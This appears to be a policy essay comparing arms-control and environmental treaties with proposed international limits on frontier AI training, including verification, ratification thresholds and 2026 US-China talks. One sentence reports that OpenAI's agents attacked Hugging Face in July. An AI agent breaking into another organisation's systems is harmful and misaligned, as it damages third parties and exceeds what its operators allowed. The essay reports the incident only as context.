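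The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence here that wide membership can be valuable. Its wide membership came after firm commitments, the opposite of the "broad, then deep" sequence that Schmalensee described. CFCs were also fairly easy to make, so a state outside the treaty could have become a new producer. Very few states could start a frontier training run, so bringing every state into an AI agreement would achieve less.

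The trade measures are more relevant to AI than the membership figures, but they depend on having large economies as members. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol early. If it stayed out of an AI agreement, refusing to buy its models or chips would probably hurt the members more than it hurt the United States.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, five states had tested a nuclear weapon: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Under the treaty, these five promised not to help other states get nuclear weapons and to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. All other parties promised not to acquire the weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

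The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other signatories to take effect, which it did in March 1970. France and China, two of the five nuclear powers, did not join until 1992, and by many accounts China helped Pakistan's weapons programme in the intervening years.

India also stayed out, calling the division into two classes of state discriminatory. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not broken the treaty, and no party left because of the test. But the test revealed a weakness in export controls. Belfield explains that Article III of the NPT forbids parties to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without IAEA safeguards. This rule did not bind suppliers outside the treaty, and governments disagreed about which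 goods it covered.

Seven supplier governments, including France, therefore began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to export goods on a common list only under safeguards, and to limit sales of technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In 1992 the group added controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, and its members agreed to supply only states that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites. The group now has 48 members.

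The Nuclear Suppliers Group based membership on who could export, so it could include suppliers missing from the nearly universal NPT. France took part 17 years before it joined the treaty. In the same way, a group of chip suppliers could include Taiwan even if an AI treaty open only to UN members could not.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group could waive its own rules when its members agreed to. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, it exempted India from its inspection requirement, although India still had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

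Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 there might be in the 1970s. The NPT is only part of the explanation, because the weapons are expensive and many states rely on American protection instead. NPT members' restraint was still worthwhile after India's test, because each additional nuclear state adds to the danger and a world with nine is safer than one with 25. Pakistan, which felt most threatened by India, was the state most likely to follow it, and tested its own weapons in 1998.

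Universal membership in the NPT was useful because dozens of states might eventually have been able to build a bomb. Perhaps twenty states are likely to develop frontier AI later, so there is a similar but weaker reason to bring them in early. The larger problem with copying the NPT closely is that it mainly restrains states without nuclear weapons. An AI version would forbid about 190 states from doing something they cannot do, while asking the United States and China only to negotiate in good faith.

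### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The test-ban treaty would restrain the nuclear powers themselves. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that negotiations in Geneva ended in August 1996 without the consensus that the forum's rules required. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. The vote bypassed the veto on the text but could not make any government ratify the treaty.

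The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states ratify it, according to ThePrint. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* identifies them as the states that had nuclear power or research reactors during the negotiations. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

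Meanwhile, 179 states have ratified the treaty. The newest is Tonga, whose ratification completed the treaty's membership in the Pacific, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). Only two of the 179, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. Each ratification by a state with no weapons programme adds to the political pressure on the nine missing states, but the pressure has had little effect. In a joint declaration published by Japan's Foreign Ministry, the treaty's supporters regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among those states.

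In Harstad's model, a rule that everyone must ratify makes holding out pointless, because a state that refuses loses the whole benefit. The test ban lacks that incentive because most nuclear powers stopped testing anyway, so a state that has not ratified still benefits from the others' restraint and remains free to resume testing. Requiring all 44 listed states to ratify also gave a veto to Egypt and Iran, neither of which has nuclear weapons. A list limited to the states that had tested would have been much shorter, but the treaty would still need ratification by the United States, China, Russia and India.

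The treaty has nevertheless had some success. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, and the states that openly carried them out had not signed. The treaty's monitoring network can detect underground explosions by the shock waves they send through the earth. More than 90 per cent of its 337 planned facilities are running, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The facilities are spread over 89 countries, so wide membership helps by providing places to put the instruments. However, inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

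This restraint depends heavily on what rivals do. Russia presented its 2023 withdrawal of ratification of the test-ban treaty as restoring the balance with the United States. In October 2025, President Trump ordered preparations for nuclear testing and accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Russia's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the country would keep its voluntary moratorium but would respond if the United States or another party tested, Interfax reported. By November 2026, Russia's envoy to the IAEA considered it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026).

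India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after 1996 without ending the other powers' moratoriums. An American test would probably have a very different effect. The specialists consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other states would follow, which would give them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Who defects therefore matters more than how many do. As the leader, the United States also has a selfish reason not to test, because it has carried out about half of all tests and can use the data in computer simulations.

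A ban on larger training runs would reduce American developers' advantage, because Chinese developers could keep training until they reached the same limit.

### How far do the comparisons carry over to AI?

Belfield compares training a frontier model to enriching uranium, because both require something that is hard to make and that governments could control. The AI supply chain is more concentrated, with far fewer manufacturers at many steps. He and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 chips, so controls could leave almost all of the chip industry unaffected. Japan also has key suppliers and cooperates closely with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

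AI chips also go out of date within years or even months, so a developer cannot stay competitive by stockpiling them, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years. A cut in supplies could therefore weaken an AI developer much faster than a nuclear programme that already has its fissile material.

But chips are only the means of making a model, and a finished model, unlike India's plutonium, is easy to copy. If a thief took a frontier model's weights, or its developer published them, controls on new chips would not get them back. The recipient would still need chips to run the model for many users, though far fewer than it took to train it. One defector from an AI agreement could therefore do more lasting damage than a defector from any of the four treaties, particularly if it released its weights.

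A training run is also harder to observe than the activities that earlier treaties restricted. Warships take years to build in open shipyards, nuclear tests shake the ground, and CFCs leave traces in the air. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Inspectors could find out, but Belfield notes that on-site inspections have often been contentious. Soviet objections to them delayed arms control during the Cold War, and the first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead.

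Private ownership adds another difficulty. Governments owned the battleships and bombs, so they could scrap a ship or stop a test by giving an order. AI developers are companies with customers, investors and trade secrets to protect. Belfield writes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent because it also regulated private companies, but those companies could sell replacements for the chemicals they gave up.

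The naval powers could turn to cruisers, and experienced nuclear states could turn to simulations. These substitutes made the limits easier to accept but let part of the competition continue. AI developers have weaker substitutes. They could earn more from existing models, build specialized systems or improve safety, but none of these would fully replace a more capable general model. The substitutes that appealed most to developers, such as getting more from the same computation, might also weaken the limit most.

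Treaties also move slowly compared with AI. The three that took effect did so 15 to 20 months after signature or adoption, and the test ban has still not taken effect after three decades. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but it agreed its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s. A treaty on training would take effect sooner if it needed only two ratifications, but its technical limits would still need frequent revision. The Washington Naval Treaty's review for new technology came after eight years. The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent, because its members designed the phase-out schedules to be revised as scientific evidence changed.

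Belfield accepts several objections to a nuclear-style regime for chips. It would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less computation, and it might add to tension with China. It could also repeat the NPT's division between states allowed a dangerous capability and states denied it. He notes, citing Egeland (2017), that critics of the treaty consider this division unfair. He thinks existing export controls already create most of these problems, and that his version would at least let an excluded state regain access by complying. That is a reasonable argument for preferring his version to the status quo, but it would not persuade a state that expected the suppliers to change the conditions.

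*International AI Institutions* argues that proposals modelled on organizations set up decades ago often underestimate how much international politics has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies instead of creating new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers nonbinding agreements to treaties. This objection seems stronger against a large new agency than against a short agreement between two governments. But American governments championed all four treaties during the negotiations, and the current administration rejects global governance of AI.

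## Which designs fit a handful of frontier states?

Governments that wanted to limit frontier training would have options between a universal treaty and a bilateral one. A small group of states could make strict promises while others made lighter ones, or it could use access to chips and customers to draw more states in. The table compares five designs, though most published proposals combine two or more of them.

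| Design | Who joins | What members promise | What happens to a defector | Role of other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal pledges alone | Nearly every state | Whatever each state chooses | Other members criticize it | Full members, mostly with nothing to restrain |
| US-China agreement | Two frontier states | Matching limits or safeguards | The other state stops holding back | None, unless they supply chips or host data centres |
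| Club with benefits | A few willing states | Common rules in return for chips, models or trade | It loses the benefits | Join by accepting the rules |
| Deep core with universal pledges around it | Frontier states and chip suppliers in the core, all others outside it | Strict limits in the core, lighter duties outside | Core members withhold chips and resume training | Report incidents and refuse to host runaway developers |
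| Common standards enforced through market access | Any state that meets the standards | Minimum rules for its own developers | Members stop trading AI products with it | Act as customers and enforce the rules |

Of the five designs, universal pledges alone are the weakest for restraining training, because only two states have a frontier developer and either could pledge nothing without a penalty. The other four need a small group to act first, and scholars of climate diplomacy have long debated whether small groups can do so.

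### The climate club and its critics

In the years before the Paris conference, many scholars lost patience with the UN climate talks and suggested that a few large emitters negotiate among themselves. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, reviews their proposals, which range from about twenty members to two. The political scientist David Victor favoured agreements built around the core interests of a small number of countries. The writer Moisés Naím looked for a "magic number", the smallest group that could have the largest effect on a problem. For climate he put it at about twenty countries, which would cover 75 to 80 per cent of emissions.

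For AI, the magic number is two. The United States and China held 90 per cent of computing capacity according to the 2025 estimate and 82 per cent according to Epoch's newer one, so these two states account for a larger share of the problem than Naím's twenty did.

Falkner identifies three arguments for small groups and has doubts about each. One is that they bargain more efficiently, because they have fewer interests to reconcile and can meet in private, where negotiators have less reason to perform for an audience. At Copenhagen in 2009, two weeks of talks among all the parties produced no treaty, and then a few leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on the Copenhagen Accord. But they did so by avoiding the hardest question, how to divide the cost of cutting emissions. A smaller meeting does not change what each government wants. This doubt applies fully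 to AI, where there are only two frontier states and they still disagree.

A club can also give its members benefits that it denies to outsiders. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in the 1940s with 23 countries that cut tariffs for one another, and its successor had 161 members by 2015. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for climate, whose members would charge a uniform 2 per cent tariff on imports from every country outside it.

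Falkner expects outsiders to fight such a tariff rather than join the club. When the European Union tried to include foreign airlines in its carbon market, the United States, China and India all challenged the plan. Nobody challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, partly because every major economy had accepted the treaty. He also doubts that any leading emitter except perhaps the EU would join a club with penalties that strict. Rewards are difficult too, because a club can't reserve a stable climate for its members and must offer something else, such as cheaper technology. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, an American-led club for clean energy, tried this and closed after five years with little visible effect on emissions.

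AI suits a club better in one respect, because governments can withhold chips and the strongest models from non-members. Access to these should attract states that want to build data centres, but the club most needs to restrain the United States, which already has the best of both. China wants computing power but may not want what Washington would sell. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best processor they can get under an export licence, as they try to build their own supply.

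China can also offer benefits of its own. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. A state shut out of an American-led club could use Chinese open-weight models, which are only months behind.

The third argument concerns legitimacy. The political scientist Robyn Eckersley proposed a Climate Council of between 8 and 23 members inside the UN process, drawn from "the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable" countries. It would prepare deals for all the parties to approve, and would give large emitters a privileged place and countries at risk from climate change a voice. Falkner replies that the great powers wanted freedom to set their own targets rather than a privileged place. They could have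 that freedom in a forum of any size, and the Paris Agreement gave it to them a few months later.

He concludes that clubs work best among states that already want the same thing. In AI, the states most willing to accept limits are mid-sized economies without frontier developers. They could agree on conditions for selling models in their markets, but a pact among them to limit training would restrain almost nobody.

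Talks between great powers can still help bring about a wider agreement. In November 2014, after nine months of bilateral negotiation, the United States and China announced a joint agreement on emissions, which many observers thought improved the chances of success at the Paris climate talks. An agreement with a deep core and universal pledges could develop in the same order, with two governments first settling the limits and other states then deciding what to pledge.

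### Four proposals for AI

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would begin with demanding commitments among a core group of states and seek to expand until every state had joined. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with power over AI development. Because the council would be small, it could change the rules quickly.

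The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², there are no restrictions.

The upper limit is well below today's frontier. The draft estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. Existing models could stay in use. The limit is so low because better algorithms and data make it possible to train more capable models with the same computation each year. For the same reason, the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.

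To enforce the limits, intelligence and police agencies would locate existing AI chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants. Factories would report new chips, and inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. States that stayed out would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary.

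The draft estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a US-China pact without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably a couple of years. A two-state agreement would therefore provide several times as much delay as a pause by one state, but the delay would still end, which is a reason to include more states.

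The main objection is that the drawbacks are very large, and the draft acknowledges most of them. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the political will does not yet exist. The ban on research seems to be the weakest part technically. Inspectors can count chips, but they would depend on interviews and whistleblowers to find banned research.

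Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would stop only models that look dangerous. It also begins with a computing threshold, but crossing it triggers an examination. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would check the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the work. Accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management, and companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much they use. The institutes would set the threshold. Thresholds in other proposals that the paper reviews run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

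This treaty would require much less than the draft ban, and a government could join without believing that catastrophe is likely. Its main weakness is its reliance on testing. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are an immature science and that even a small change in a prompt can alter the result. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A developer could therefore dispute the judgement behind a pause. Each government would also have a reason to appoint lenient examiners for its own companies. The treaty puts more of the burden of proof on the developer by letting institutes demand a safety case, a reasoned argument that risks stay below a set level.

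Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is closer to a club. Each state would regulate frontier AI at home, an international agency would certify those rules, and members would not sell advanced chips to states without a certificate. Belfield accepts some objections, such as smuggling, but the main difficulty is that the penalty would not affect all states equally. The United States could hardly lose access to chips that its own companies design. China already faces export controls, so threatening to cut off its supply has less force than it would have had ten years ago. The agreement would work best on states that aren't yet at the frontier.

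Jurisdictional certification applies a similar penalty to trade in general. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, much as international bodies check how governments regulate aviation and shipping. National regulators would deal with the companies, so international inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. Members would refuse to import any goods made with an uncertified state's AI, and they could stop selling that state chips.

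Trager and colleagues suggest making this enforcement a condition of the certificate. Suppose Brazil has a certificate and a country that supplies it with AI products loses its own. If Brazil kept buying those products, it could lose its certificate too, and the other members would then have to stop buying from Brazil. Penalties usually fail because each state hopes that others will impose them. Under this rule, a state could avoid imposing them only if the others cooperated.

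This design gives states without frontier developers the largest role, since the penalty is losing access to their markets. But the penalty is hard to use against the states that matter most. Members that decertified the United States would have to give up products containing American AI, which their own firms use. It may also be hard to tell whether a foreign supplier used AI from an uncertified state to design a part. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could escape it by moving a project into its military. Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and think civilian rules could serve as practice for it. They also suggest that a small group of states might start the scheme and expand it later.

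### Which states could block a treaty?

All four proposals need both frontier states, and negotiators could make their membership a condition for entry into force. The Paris Agreement's rule would not guarantee this. If an AI treaty took effect once its members held at least 55 per cent of the world's computing capacity, the United States could meet that threshold without China. In 2025, the United States held 75 per cent, China 15, the European Union 5 and everyone else 5.

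Without the United States, all the other states together hold 25 per cent, so the treaty could not take effect. Without China, the others hold 85 per cent, far more than the rule requires. The United States could even meet the 55 per cent by itself. In general, a state is indispensable only when the threshold is higher than the share everyone else holds:

| Share required | Possible without the US? | Possible without China? | Possible without the EU? |
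|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 85% | No | Yes, if all others join | Yes |
| 86% | No | No | Yes |
| 96% | No | No | No |

Only a threshold above 85 per cent gives each frontier state a veto over the treaty. Neither then has to worry that the treaty will bind it while the other stays out, but a reluctant government can demand concessions before it ratifies. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, that treaty's 55 per cent rule made Russia's ratification decisive, and Russia won the EU's support for its entry into the World Trade Organization before ratifying in 2004.

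The threshold also depends on whose figures the negotiators use. Epoch's newer figures put China's share at about 10 per cent, so the threshold would have to be above 90 per cent to make China's ratification necessary. The remaining states hold about 18 per cent, so any group of them with a combined 10 per cent could also block the treaty. Smuggled chips make China's share still less certain. It would be simpler to name the two states whose ratification the treaty needs, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty named three. Requiring 55 parties as well would only add delay.

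Negotiators would also need a rule for withdrawal. The Paris Agreement has remained in force without the United States, but a training limit would not last if it still bound one frontier state after the other had left. If either state leaves, the treaty could suspend its limits after a notice period in which inspections continue.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts on the subject in Geneva in 2024. At that week's summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White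 House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue and said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

The incident channel could matter if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, because the victim would need to know whether the intrusion was a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. A stolen model and a market crash might both qualify.

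Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the countries, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. In the speech as reported, he did not propose a limit on training.

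Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, the US had tightened its controls on chip technology, and China had threatened countermeasures. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

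Trump opposed "globalist regulation" of AI at the regional summit the same day, but on 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The two remarks are compatible if he objects to other countries setting limits but not to limits themselves. In that case, a bilateral agreement may be the only one of the five designs he would consider.

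At the same briefing Trump said his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried that out, a limit on training at home would be harder to escape, and fewer host countries would need to cooperate. But such a ban contradicts the offer his science adviser, Kratsios, made in February to help build AI infrastructure abroad.

By the end of November, the only specific promise from Shenzhen was the understanding on human control of major military decisions, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

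### Why both governments resist enforceable terms

Chatham House attributes this resistance to each side's interests. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no need for an international limit. China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes. Each hopes superintelligence will give it a lasting strategic advantage and fears what would happen if the other developed it first. Companies also resist costly rules, and governments lack the money and skills to overrule them. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major laboratories spend in a week.

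The point about American interests is only partly right. Washington can regulate OpenAI by itself, but no domestic law will slow DeepSeek. China's agreement would be valuable to Americans if they wanted any limits on AI, so the obstacle is that they don't want them.

Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only in a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more damaging politically than coordinating. Events in 2026 slightly support this. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September, though the reports do not establish that one led to the other. The channel obliges neither side to slow down, so it would probably take a worse crisis to produce real limits.

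In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published on the legal site Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should refuse binding limits even if others offer to accept them. They write that America leads in AI and that such limits would hold it back while its rivals caught up or moved ahead. They expect authoritarian states to ignore these treaties, because states cheat when their security is at stake. They also argue that people cannot agree on what a "safe" or "aligned" model is even within one country, and that checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which they think nobody would grant. Nuclear weapons were easier to monitor because their components were scarce and hard to move.

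The proposals address some of these problems. States can agree to limit computation without sharing a definition of safety, though under the conditional treaty examiners would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable. Inspectors who track chips also need less access to the models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft assumes that the parties distrust each other and lets the United States and China verify each other's conduct independently.

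Cheating is harder to rule out. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing capacity. Sales records would not show where those chips are, so inspectors would have to find them by other means before anyone could trust a limit. Blaming only authoritarian states for avoiding commitments is also unfair. McBride and Thierer cite China's refusal to sign a nonbinding text on military AI, but two weeks after their article appeared, the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement, which China accepted.

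McBride and Thierer make their strongest argument about the American lead. A mutual limit would bind China too, so the United States would not fall behind, but it would lose much of its advantage, as the draft treaty acknowledges. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how dangerous frontier AI is. The draft's supporters consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable, while McBride and Thierer cite research suggesting that fears of AI-enabled weapons are overblown. Because the two sides disagree so much about the danger, better verification will not settle whether to accept the limit.

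### Pledge-and-review among frontier states only

A smaller version of pledge-and-review could start with the United States and China, and would not ask either government to accept terms written by the other. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could join as chip suppliers, followed by Japan, which has important equipment makers, and perhaps the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as hosts of data centres, for a total of eight members.

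China would not join an agreement that treated Taiwan as an equal state, but the agreement could copy the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, to which both belong. The forum's members are "economies", and Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei".

Each frontier state would write its own pledge under shared headings. The pledge would state the largest training run the state will permit, counted in operations; the tests its developers must pass before using a new model internally; the protection it requires for model weights; and the conditions for publishing them. A supplier would pledge which data centres it will sell to. Governments could begin with the items they found easiest, such as the testing methods Bessent mentioned.

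The pledges would take effect together, and only if every member accepted the whole set. This kind of vote helped in the Auckland experiment, and eight governments might manage it. The members would repeat the process every six months, which is roughly how far Chinese developers trail American ones. At each review they would compare incident reports, chip records and test results, in private where necessary.

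Limiting pledge-and-review to the frontier states, with pledges in common units, would remove several faults of the universal version. Every pledge would come from a state with something to restrain or withhold, and common units would prevent the mix of baselines that made the first climate pledges hard to compare. Fewer states would hold vetoes. Harstad's result that breadth is not worthwhile among two or three parties would no longer count against the agreement, because nobody would be loosening it to attract more members.

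The pledges could still be shallow. Falkner's point that the great powers want to set their own level of ambition explains both why Washington and Beijing might join and why they might promise very little. On the earlier calculation from Harstad's model, such pledges are a better choice than a strict agreement only if the chance of strict talks succeeding is below a threshold of 19 to 44 per cent. Chan's assessment suggests it is currently lower than that.

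The two states could get more from the procedure by adding a common limit. Each would name the tightest cap on training that it would accept for both, and the looser cap would apply to both. As in the Munich experiments, a government could then propose a strict limit without fear of being held back alone. Suppose that Beijing proposed 4 units of computation and Washington 6. The limit for both would be 6, which might restrain American developers but still be more than Chinese firms could afford. China would then have to offer something else of value, such as a pledge not to publish the weights of its strongest models.

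Two problems would remain whatever the pledges contained. First, an American president who promises a limit must be able to impose it on private companies, but the White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary. Beijing has more direct control over its developers, so the two pledges would not be equally reliable until Congress passed a law. Second, states outside the group would have no say in risks that affect them. The members could publish their pledges and answer questions at the UN's Global Dialogue, where other states could raise concerns but not vote. If a company elsewhere came within a year or two of the frontier, its government would have to join, since the members' restraint would soon depend on it.
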